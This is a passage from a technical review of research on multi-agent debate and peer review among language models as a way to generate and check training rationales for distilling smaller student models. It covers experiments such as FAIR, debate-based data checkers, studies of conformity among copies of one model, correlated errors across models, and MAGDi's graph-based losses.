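The nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from fact-checking. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, had GPT-3.5 explain verdicts on political claims from supplied evidence. In their version of debate, two agents look for errors in a finished explanation, read each other's criticism and revise it until a judge model finds that they agree. Another agent then rewrites the explanation. Human annotators went through 20 explanations from each method, sentence by sentence:

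| Method | Errors in 20 explanations | Explanations without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct explanation | 25 | 4 |
| Reasoning first, then explanation | 42 | 1 |
| One agent revises its own explanation | 32 | 4 |
| Debate about errors, then revision | 17 | 6 |

Here revision helped only when it followed debate. This is encouraging and fits the earlier example of the 22 games, in which a false count of losses survived because the debaters were looking for an answer rather than for mistakes. But 20 explanations are very few, and the totals are not adjusted for length. One of the debaters also worked from the same list of error types as the annotators, which may favour debate. The errors were mostly departures from a source text, so the result is weak evidence about invalid deductions.

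Kim and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 Turbo in place of the human annotators. It gave every method close to full marks, which would have hidden the difference between them, and its scores barely correlated with the human judgments (0.15 at best).

The missing experiment in mathematics could be small. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training find the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets. If debate halved the rate on MATH, a comparison of about 210 right-answer rationales written with debate and as many without would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a halving on GSM8K, where errors are rarer, would take about 1,300 per group.

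### Peer review among teachers

There is more evidence for a related method, in which several models score finished rationales and developers discard those with low scores. *Learning from Committee* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, Fault-Aware Distillation via Peer-Review (FAIR). The student first answers the training questions, and FAIR keeps only those it gets wrong. Three teachers (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral-8x7B) each write a rationale from the question alone. The other two teachers read it along with the correct answer and score its correctness and soundness from 1 to 5. A rationale enters the training set if its average score is at least 4. The teachers also explain the student's original mistakes, and these explanations carry half the weight in training.

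In one example, Josh makes 12 bracelets at a profit of $0.50 each, buys a box of cookies and has $3 left, so the cookies cost $3. GPT-3.5's worked solution scores two 5s, while Gemini's bare answer of "15" scores a 1 and a 2. Another question asks whether a Toyota Supra would lag behind at a Nascar rally. GPT-3.5 answers "false" but argues that the car would struggle to keep up, which supports "true". Its scores of 4 and 2 average 3, so the rationale is excluded.

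Li and colleagues introduced the review because they had noticed flawed rationales behind right answers, mainly in tasks with a few fixed options. In mathematics, they argue, the final number depends closely on the working. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a teacher can really solve 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 80. It will guess right on about 20, so half of its 40 right answers are luck, whereas a blind guess at a number almost never succeeds. (Real teachers do better than this. GPT-3.5 got exactly 40 of 100 questions right in a sample from LogiQA, a four-option logic test, and Li and colleagues judged only 6 of those rationales flawed.)

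The argument holds for the grade-school problems it was tested on, as the 3.5% in *ProcessBench* shows. It fails on harder mathematics, where a right number often follows a wrong step. According to *Step-KTO* (2025), a judge model found errors in 27.3% of the solutions in which an 8-billion-parameter model reached the right answer on MATH-500. Guessing is also common on harder problems. Logical fallacies and guessing made up most of the flaws in the olympiad solutions that annotators examined for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025). *EngTrace* (2025) reports arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of leading models' correctly answered engineering problems, depending on the model.

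### What the peer-review experiment can support

Li and colleagues measured the effect of review mainly through the accuracy of the trained students. StrategyQA consists of true-or-false questions that need some general knowledge. Llama2-7B is the student they studied most closely, and Llama3.1-8B is a newer one:

| Accuracy, % | Llama2-7B, GSM8K | Llama2-7B, StrategyQA | Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B, StrategyQA |
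|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.62 | 47.02 | 74.00 | 63.03 |
| Best single teacher | 30.71 | 62.70 | 77.94 | 71.62 |
| Three teachers, no review | 29.65 | 56.62 | 76.57 | 70.89 |
| Three teachers with review | 36.24 | 67.69 | 79.30 | 73.07 |

Adding teachers without review did not help. With review, Llama2-7B gained 6.6 points on GSM8K and 11.1 on StrategyQA over the unreviewed version. Llama3.1-8B gained 2.7 and 2.2 points, perhaps because it already performed nearly as well as its teachers and had far fewer mistakes to train on.

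The student's gain from peer review in FAIR may come from removing rationales with wrong final answers, rather than from catching bad reasoning behind correct ones. FAIR has no separate answer filter, and the printed examples show reviewers scoring rationales with wrong final answers, so the unreviewed training set presumably contained many of them. The teachers get between 74% and 78% of GSM8K test questions right, so about a quarter of their unreviewed rationales would end in the wrong number, and probably more on questions the student had already failed. An answer filter would remove those. The experiment did not test three teachers with an answer filter and no review, which would show whether review adds anything beyond filtering answers.

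The amount of data seems to matter less. Llama2-7B got 6,236 GSM8K training questions wrong, and the reviewed set contained 6,167 rationales, apparently one for each question left after review. Review removed about 1% of the GSM8K questions and 9% of the StrategyQA questions, so it is very unlikely to have helped by supplying more examples.

The LogiQA counts are puzzling, though, because the reviewed set covers 95% of the questions that Llama2-7B got wrong (5,840 of 6,159), but the three teachers answered only 40, 38 and 35 correctly in the sample of 100 questions. At least one teacher would be right on about 76% of questions if their errors were independent, and on fewer if their errors overlapped. Either the teachers had several attempts at each question or the reviewers accepted many wrong answers.

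The best evidence on the rationales themselves comes from a small manual check. In that LogiQA sample, the teachers produced 113 rationales with correct answers. Peer review accepted 102 of them, while Li and colleagues read all 113 and accepted 92. They report that peer review was 90.35% accurate, but they calculated this by dividing the number of rationales they accepted by the number peer review accepted, then averaging across the teachers. By the same measure, a reviewer that accepted every rationale would score 81%.

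At best, the reviewers rejected 11 of the 21 flawed rationales and none of the 92 sound ones, so the flawed share fell from 18.6% to 9.8% among the 102 that passed. For each sound rationale they rejected, they caught one fewer flawed one. Peer review therefore probably removes some bad reasoning that an answer filter would keep, but about half of it or more remains.

This process is not debate, because the reviewers do not see each other's scores, the writer cannot reply, and no rationale changes. FAIR shows how useful other models' opinions are as a filter, but not whether several reviewers are better than one. With two teachers, and so one reviewer per rationale, Llama2-7B scored between 27.4% and 32.4% on GSM8K, compared with 36.2% with three teachers. But the third teacher also writes rationales, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

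### Reviewers who know the answer

FAIR's reviewers could see the correct answer, which makes it easy to reject a rationale without following its argument. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and marked the first false step in each solution that had one. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of these errors did little harm, and only two undermined the argument for the answer.

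Eight models of varying strength, again including Gemini 3.1 Pro, then looked for errors, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised their balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%. This measure averages the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed. But a rule that flags every solution whose answer differs from the key, without reading the reasoning, would reach 89%, so the gain may not show that the models checked the reasoning better.

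The improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that the models flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points (confidence interval −20 to +3). The fall may be due to chance, since there were only 24 such solutions. Still, there was no sign of improvement on them, even though the prompt had warned the models that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

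This makes it more likely that much of FAIR's gain came from removing wrong answers. The manual check on LogiQA suggests that FAIR's reviewers also caught some flawed reasoning, though nobody knows how many flaws they would have caught without seeing the correct answer. It would be better to remove rationales with wrong answers first, then have reviewers judge the rest without seeing the correct answer.

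A false answer key makes reviewers miss even more flawed solutions. Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the models that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct. The models then flagged such solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had earlier located the first false step exactly, it now passed the solution. Developers who have no key and show reviewers the debaters' consensus label risk the same effect whenever the consensus is wrong.

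The reverse error, flagging sound solutions, wastes good data. When the researchers paired sound solutions with a false "correct" answer, flags rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags marked a step in the middle of the reasoning. Published answer keys can also be wrong. Of the 99 questions from the exam that the team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

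### Debate as a checker

Debate may be more useful for checking text than for writing it. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested debate on cleaning data tables, with one model proposing an output and another criticizing it. When the task was to find faulty cells, debate between two instances of Claude 4 Sonnet raised precision (the share of flagged cells that were faulty) from 28% to 69%, and the share of faulty cells found from 17% to 44%. In debates over how to write a cleaning procedure, the critics invented objections and the writers accepted them. Debate left Claude's results on this task about the same and made those of three other models worse by 13 to 16 points.

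Parmar and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a critic can verify its objections, since a claim about one cell can be checked against the table. Debate outperformed a single agent at writing procedures by 5.3 points once the critic could run code and the writer acted only on objections that cited evidence in the data. A single agent that checked its own work with the same tools did not improve. Some of the detection gains are less reliable, and Gemini's almost disappeared when the single agent received clearer formatting instructions.

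Scale, which sells training data to AI developers, uses debate to check expert-level reasoning problems and their solutions. Two models solve the problem independently and debate if they disagree with each other or with the proposed solution, and a third model gives the verdict. On the company's most advanced dataset, debate caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. It also flagged correct answers more often, by an average of 29 percentage points.

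Scale describes the checker as precise but publishes no figure for precision, though its other results give a rough upper limit. Half of the answers in its tests were wrong, so if debate flagged 82% of those and at least 29% of the correct ones, at most 74% of the flags were justified. Wrong answers are rarer in real use. Before the company introduced the checker, its last reviewers flagged about 9% of items. If that is the share of answers that are wrong, at most 22% of the flags would be justified. Debate still seems to tell right from wrong answers better than the single model did, because the share of wrong answers flagged rose by twice as much as the share of correct answers flagged. But these results come from a company that profits if customers trust its data, and no outside group has repeated the test.

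Scale also sorted its test examples by whether the answer was correct. For the public benchmarks, it generated wrong answers with plausible reasoning, but it did not test correct answers whose reasoning contained a false step.

Yeadon and colleagues come closer to that case because they used debate to help label their physics solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 marked the first error, GPT-5.5 challenged the verdict, and Claude replied. Claude then gave a final verdict after seeing a separate annotation by GPT-5.5. Physicists independently labelled about three quarters of the same solutions. The debate and the physicists agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of cases, and when both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time. In a smaller pilot, human annotators agreed with one another 86% of the time on whether there was an error and 43% of the time on the step, so debate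 may agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other. However, the study did not include a single-model annotator for comparison. The lead author also had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step.

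## Experiments with debaters that share a model and its biases

Most debates use copies of one model. The copies differ only through random sampling of their outputs, so they tend to share the model's false beliefs, and theory predicts that they will rarely correct these beliefs in one another. Experiments comparing debate with agents working alone mostly support this prediction, although some published measures overstate peer pressure.

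### Ten copies of a small model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of ten copies of the same model, using three different models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The teams worked for three rounds on hard questions from two sets, GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard has four-option questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic. From round two on, each agent saw its own last answer and the other nine agents' answers, confidence ratings and shortened rationales. The most common answer became the team's answer.

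In one control, agents revised their answers with the same instructions but no peer responses. In the other, they read rationales for unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone changes their answers.

| Accuracy, % | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated rationales | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
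| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate scored below revising alone in all six cases and used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Qwen's score rose from 25.6% to 58.8% with debate, but it rose even more in the control where Qwen read about other problems, so the rise does not by itself show that debate helped. Four of the six gaps between debate and the better control are statistically significant. However, most rows come from three runs over the same 100 questions, which the test treats as 300 separate questions, so gaps of a few points are less certain than they look.

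A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen did no better, scoring 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% when revising alone. None of its teams changed their answer in the last round. Debate did better with Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. That model scored 90% on MMLU-Hard with debate and 87% alone, but 72.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 73.6% alone. A gain of three questions in a hundred is weak evidence, but most leading models now reason this way, and the poor results of the older small models may not apply to them.

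### What the measures of failure count

Bertalanič and Fortuna report how often agents abandon right answers from one round to the next, which is the rate $h$ in the theory above, and how often they correct wrong ones, which is $c$. Together these give the accuracy at which the two effects would cancel out, $c/(c+h)$:

| | Right answers spoiled, % | Wrong answers corrected, % | Balance point, % | Agents' accuracy after debate, % |
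|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 6.9 | 18.8 | 73 | 56.1 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 70.0 | 10.7 | 13 | 14.4 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 10.9 | 8.0 | 42 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 12.9 | 18.9 | 59 | 59.9 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 14.8 | 17.7 | 54 | 59.0 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 21.4 | 15.8 | 42 | 43.8 |

In four of the six cases the agents ended within five points of the balance point, so more rounds at the same rates would have gained them little. Only Qwen on GSM-Hard still had much room to improve.

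Ministral's 70% does not come from a shared error. Its agents agreed with one another less after debate than after revising alone (42% against 55%), so they must have abandoned right answers for many different wrong ones. In 100 cases Ministral solved a problem by revising alone but failed it in debate, and in 56 of those most of the debaters had started with the right answer. Seeing other agents' working seems to have led this model into errors. Models also abandon some right answers without seeing other agents' work. On GSM-Hard, Qwen abandoned 6.2% of its right answers when revising alone, compared with 6.9% in debate.

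The study measures conformity as the share of agents that give the answer most of their peers gave in the previous round. This share reached 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna interpret this as agents giving up their own reasoning, but in their supplementary experiments the measure also counts agents that held the majority answer all along, and this seems to be true in the rest of the study too. Qwen's agents already agreed with one another at a rate of 87% on these questions before reading anything. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the measure reached 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of agents changed their answer.

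The agents agree more after debate than after revising alone, which is a better sign of peer influence. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, agreement was 90% after debate and 82% after revising alone, but accuracy was six points lower after debate. Llama's agreement on the same questions was 80% after debate and 64% after revising alone, and debate again did not improve accuracy.

The last measure is the gap between the share of questions on which at least one agent ends with the right answer and the share on which the vote picks it. The largest gap after debate was 32.3 points, for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one agent was right on 53.0% of problems and the team on 20.7%. The gap also grows when agents disagree, so a wide gap does not always mean that debate did damage. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was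 wider for all three models when agents revised alone than when they debated (for Llama, 41.7 points against 24.3).

### One model in three roles

Developers often try to make copies of a model less alike by giving them different roles. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested this with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat deciding whether a text supports a claim. Their prompts made one a skeptic, one an advocate for the claim and one an expert in the subject. Each copy read the same evidence and gave a verdict, then read the others' arguments and gave a second verdict. A fixed rule combined the final verdicts.

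On six benchmarks with 1,950 examples in total, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below. The single judge was a different model from the panel's, GPT-5 mini, so these differences do not measure the effect of debate. When Ji replaced the single judge with a reasoning model on the benchmark where the panel had led by 8.5 points, the panel trailed by 1.3 points.

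Ji also turned the arguments in the debate records into numerical representations and measured how far each second-round argument was from the first-round text, where zero means the same content. The median distance was 0.07. Second-round arguments were closer to what peers had written (0.09) than to the agent's own first argument (0.15), so agents seem to have largely repeated one another. However, this measure could miss the changes that matter for step errors. Replacing "14 losses" with "7 losses" corrects the rationale in the 22-game example but would barely change its numerical representation.

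Ji also measured how strongly the agents' errors correlate. If two agents are each wrong on a share $p$ of questions and their errors have a correlation of $\varphi$, then when one is wrong, the other is wrong with probability

$$p + \varphi\,(1-p)$$

Across all six benchmarks, the correlation between errors was 0.86 for the advocate and the expert, and 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate. If each agent errs 20% of the time, then when one agent in a pair is wrong, the other is also wrong 89% of the time for the first pair and 62% for the second. With independent errors, it would be wrong 20% of the time.

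The skeptic's errors were most independent on a benchmark of claims from Wikipedia, where their correlation with the advocate's errors was only 0.29. So a role can add some diversity, but the advocate and the expert could still outvote the skeptic. The highest correlation, 0.98, came from a benchmark on which the panel rejected nearly every claim, so all three agents were wrong about the same supported claims.

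Better role prompts did not remove the shared errors. On 120 test examples, the panel got the same 49 wrong under all eight sets of prompts that Ji tried, mostly by rejecting claims that the evidence supported. The best set raised accuracy by 5.8 points, and all the gain came from seven examples that the panel had previously declined to answer.

### How often different models make the same mistake

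Debate between different models can help only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a test that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Two models from the same company agreed on a wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first test, and 7 on the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

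Some of this agreement has causes other than a shared belief. A wrong option may tempt any careless reader, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for how often other models choose it. The answer key may also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions on a test of about 12,000. On seven of those, at least 36 models gave the same answer, apparently because the questions were flawed. In such cases, an answer filter would discard good rationales.

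More recent models are not clearly more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two responses is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as those of different Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. If two judges each err 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.42 means that the second is wrong in 54% of the cases where the first is wrong, while a correlation of 0.07 means that it is wrong in 26% of them. Adding a weaker open-weight model may therefore give more independence than adding a second leading model, but the weaker model also makes more errors.

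Averages over pairs of models also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than expected from their pairwise correlations, and the discrepancy remained when only one model from each company was included. The estimate is rough because it rests on 22 questions. When all the models are wrong on a question, a debate among them starts without a correct answer.

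*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.77, among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This figure probably exaggerates how much the models share. Two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance make identical errors, even if they arrived at 50% for unrelated reasons.

### Debates among different models

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared same-model and mixed debate directly. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Half of the groups appear here, with accuracy in percent before and after debate:

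| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 comparisons for mixed groups and in 6 of the 9 for same-model groups. Accuracy fell by an average of about 2.0 points in mixed groups and 2.5 in same-model groups, so mixing models made almost no difference. Many of the individual changes are within the margin of error, but debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. No mixed group finished more than 0.2 points above three copies of GPT-4o-mini, so a developer with access to that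 clearly better model would have gained almost nothing by adding the others.

Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, hoping this would make them conform less. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two mixed teams, with five copies of each model. The team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard through debate, compared with 50.0% when the same agents revised alone. Its debate score was also far above what either model achieved in debates with itself. In the other three comparisons, debate scored between 1.3 and 6.5 points lower than revising alone.

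They also report that Qwen did much worse on GSM-Hard with Llama than with copies of itself (33.7% against 58.8%), but this comparison looks unreliable. Before any exchange, at least one agent in the mixed team was right on only 19.3% of the problems. A single Qwen agent was right on 25.6% in the main experiment, so a team with five of them should have had at least one right answer more often than that. Perhaps the mixed team had harder problems or the set-up differed in some other way.

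*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* reports more encouraging results. Wu, Li and Li used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who can do either. Three agents first proposed a role for every character, then discussed the characters one by one. On four-character puzzles, the agents' average accuracy rose from 35% to 77%. However, Wu, Li and Li did not test agents that worked through the characters one by one without discussion, so the step-by-step procedure could account for much of the gain.

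The strength of the models mattered most in these puzzles. A mixed team of strong models (GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini) did slightly better than three copies of GPT-5-nano. Wu and colleagues credit the mixed team's diversity, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini may just be better at the puzzles than GPT-5-nano.

The study also measured how often agents recover from a shared error. Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority kept the right answer over 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority ended with the right answer 34% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% for GPT-5-mini and, in one team, 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Other things being equal, final accuracy was about 8.5 points higher when the agents had no clear majority at the start.

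### Other remedies

Mixed groups may do better with different instructions. Chen and colleagues found that debaters waste much of their diversity when they seek consensus. They asked pairs of models to look for errors in GPT-4's responses, with each model supplying evidence that the other had missed. The debaters also had to look for weaknesses in their own case and support their claims with quotations, which a program matched against the source. A judge model gave the verdict. The score, out of 100, gave more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms.

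When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama-3.1-70B, which is about equally good at this task, the pair scored 2.1 to 2.6 points above the better of the two working alone, depending on which one also served as judge. GPT-4o-mini paired with the weaker Mistral Small scored 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. The new instructions beat consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points on average, but they recover only a small part of the gain that perfect pooling would achieve.

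Stated confidence helps little unless developers train models to report it well. In the first round of Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on GSM-Hard, 78% to 96% of the confidence ratings were the maximum of 100, depending on the model. Qwen's ratings averaged 99.1 for right answers and 97.6 for wrong ones. If 25.6% of the answers are right, weighting all the answers by these ratings raises the right answers' share of the total weight to 25.9%. On MMLU-Hard, debate made the ratings even less informative. In Ji's panel, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.10. Wu and colleagues found that letting agents see one another's confidence had no significant effect on accuracy.

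More randomness in the first answers did not help either. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised Qwen's sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, initial agreement on GSM-Hard fell from 58% to 50%, but debate raised it to 83% and accuracy barely changed. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, but they still come from the same model with the same biases.

Agents can also share an error because they all read the same slanted question. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, give the example of a question that presupposes small doses of the flavour enhancer MSG are harmful by asking which of its health risks science has proven. They posed each question in three versions, one neutral and two slanted in opposite directions, and measured robustness as the share of questions that a model answered correctly in all three. Ordinary debate among copies of a model lowered this share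 in seven of nine combinations of model and test. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share fell from 30% to 12% for Mistral-7B and from 4% to 2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Their remedy, MoLaCE, varies the slant inside a single model. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in slant and average the differences in the model's internal activations, which gives a direction $v$. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this direction to its activations $h$ in a middle layer:

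$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Values of $\alpha$ from −3 to 3 produce versions of the model that lean different ways. MoLaCE averages their predictions for each next word, with weights that depend on how closely the prompt aligns with $v$. This raised robustness on TruthfulQA to 59% for Mistral and 23% for Llama, and helped in eight of the nine combinations. Adding debate to MoLaCE improved results in six combinations and made them worse in three.

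These gains are large, but the comparison with debate is rough. Nearly all the debate scores on TruthfulQA are multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the debates covered only 99 of its 817 questions. MoLaCE needs access to a model's activations, which rules out most proprietary teachers, and it targets slanted wording rather than false beliefs in general. Kim and Torr did not test it on multi-step reasoning.

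Ji recommends giving agents different evidence, such as separately retrieved documents or different tools, but did not test this. Data-cleaning experiments by Parmar and colleagues lend the idea some support. Debate over cleaning procedures beat a single agent only after the critic could run code, whose output does not depend on what the debaters believe.

### Which failures reach the training set

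When developers filter rationales against an answer key, a wrong answer that all the debaters share removes a question from the training set but does not teach the student anything false. Debate among copies of a model seems to lose more questions this way than having each copy revise its answer alone. On GSM-Hard, at least one of ten Ministral agents ended with the right number on 53% of problems after debate and 67% after revising alone. For Llama, the figures were 49% and 55%. For Qwen, the figure was 64.5% after debate, and the paper gives both 65.7% and 70.3% for revising alone.

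Without an answer key, a wrong answer that the debaters share becomes the consensus label. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment with Qwen on MMLU-Hard, about 39 of every 100 labels would have been wrong after debate, compared with 33 after revising alone. The debaters also agreed more, so a filter based on agreement would have made the worse labels look more reliable. Checking labels with another model solves only part of the problem. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same company.

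Checking answers against a perfect key does not remove a false premise that all the debaters share if their answer is right. If all three agents in the 22-game example wrote C's rationale with its 14 losses, none of them would have a reason to object. The student would then see the same false statement three times, whereas a debate among agents with different errors might have exposed it. None of these experiments measured how often this happens, though some assessed the debaters' reasoning in other ways. Wu and colleagues had a model rate the soundness of arguments, Chen and colleagues had a rater mark claims as supported or contradicted, and Ji scored 3,000 rationales with automatic measures such as coherence. Shared false premises behind right answers are probably more common on questions with a few fixed options, where a false premise can easily lead to the right letter.

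None of the experiments trained a student on the debates either, so they leave open whether a student picks up its teachers' shared bias and whether debate makes that more likely. To test this directly, researchers could give the same slanted questions, like those of Kim and Torr, to a group of debaters and to agents working alone, keep equal numbers of rationales with correct answers from each, and train one student on each set. They could then ask both students neutral questions and count how often each student's reasoning repeats the false premise.

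## Student experiments with discussions among GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard

MAGDi (Chen et al., 2024) was an early attempt to train a small model on discussions among several large ones. Chen and colleagues added its components one at a time, so their results give some idea of how much the discussion itself contributed. Luo and colleagues later distilled far more debates, but the MAGDi discussions are public, and other researchers have since trained students on them.

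### From discussion to graph

The teachers were GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, and they followed the protocol of *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023). This protocol resembles the debates described earlier, but the models also exchange confidence ratings, and they stop when all three agree or after three rounds of revision. Each model's prompt includes a few human explanations that had led one of the other models to correct a wrong answer.

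Those human explanations may matter a good deal. In a test of ReConcile on StrategyQA, with ChatGPT in place of GPT-4, the models' confidence-weighted vote was right 74.3% of the time before discussion and 79.0% after two rounds. Without the human explanations, the vote was right only 74.5% of the time after discussion, so the models seem to have gained little from one another's reasoning alone. This is uncertain because the test used just 100 questions, but the MAGDi discussions followed the same protocol and may also have benefited from human examples.

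MAGDi represents each discussion as a graph. Each response is a node, labeled right or wrong based only on its final answer. Edges connect each response to the three responses in the next round, which the models wrote after reading it. Including the three initial responses, a one-round discussion has 6 nodes and 9 edges, and a three-round discussion has 12 nodes and 27 edges.

Chen and colleagues built 1,000 graphs for each of five tasks: StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In 2,533 of the 5,000 cases the models agreed immediately, so there was no discussion and the graph had three nodes and no edges. This happened on 22% of MATH questions and 74% of ARC questions.

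The three models sometimes agreed at once on a wrong answer. In *Overtaught, Underlearned*, Zhou and colleagues give statistics on the released graphs for every task except MATH. These statistics imply that this happened on about 69 of the 719 StrategyQA questions where the models agreed at once, and on about 43 of the 306 from CommonsenseQA. A few of these may be mistakes in the answer key instead. Because the protocol stops at agreement, no model challenged the shared errors.

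### The three losses

MAGDi's first loss, $\mathcal{L}^{+}$, is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, summed over $V^+$, the set of responses with right answers.

The second loss also uses $V^-$, the responses with wrong answers. An added layer turns the student's internal representation of each response into a score $s$ between −1 and 1, and the loss compares right and wrong responses in pairs:

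$$\mathcal{L}^{-} = \sum_{x^+ \in V^+} \sum_{x^- \in V^-} \max(0,\; \rho - s_{x^+} + s_{x^-})$$

Chen and colleagues set the margin $\rho$ to 1. If the right response scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, the pair adds 0.5 to the loss. If they score 0.7 and −0.4, the pair adds nothing, because the gap is wider than the margin.

For the third loss, a small graph network classifies each node as right or wrong, taking account of the nodes connected to it. It starts from the student's representations $h$ of the responses and updates them twice:

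$$h^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(D^{-1} M h^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big)$$

The matrix $M$ records which nodes are connected, and it connects every node to itself. $D$ counts the connections, so $D^{-1}M$ replaces each representation with the average of itself and its neighbours. $W$ contains learned weights, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The network then gives each node's true label a probability $\hat{y}_x$, and the loss is

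$$\mathcal{L}_{I} = -\sum_{x \in V} \log \hat{y}_x$$

Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, $\alpha\mathcal{L}^{+} + \beta\mathcal{L}^{-} + \gamma\mathcal{L}_{I}$. Only the first directly trains the student to generate text. The other two change the representations that the student also uses for generation, in the hope that a model that can tell right responses from wrong ones will produce more right ones. Chen and colleagues discard the graph network after training, and the student answers from the question alone.

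### How much of the gain comes from discussion

The main student was Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a separate copy for each task. Each row of the table after the second adds something to the row above it:

| Accuracy, % | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 61.57 | 57.89 | 60.32 | 44.05 | 7.02 | 46.17 |
| GPT-4 alone | 69.96 | 66.87 | 68.91 | 47.38 | 8.24 | 52.27 |
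| Three teachers, before discussion | 71.18 | 67.36 | 72.06 | 48.52 | 9.72 | 53.77 |
| + right answers from after discussion | 71.62 | 69.31 | 72.34 | 50.11 | 10.66 | 54.81 |
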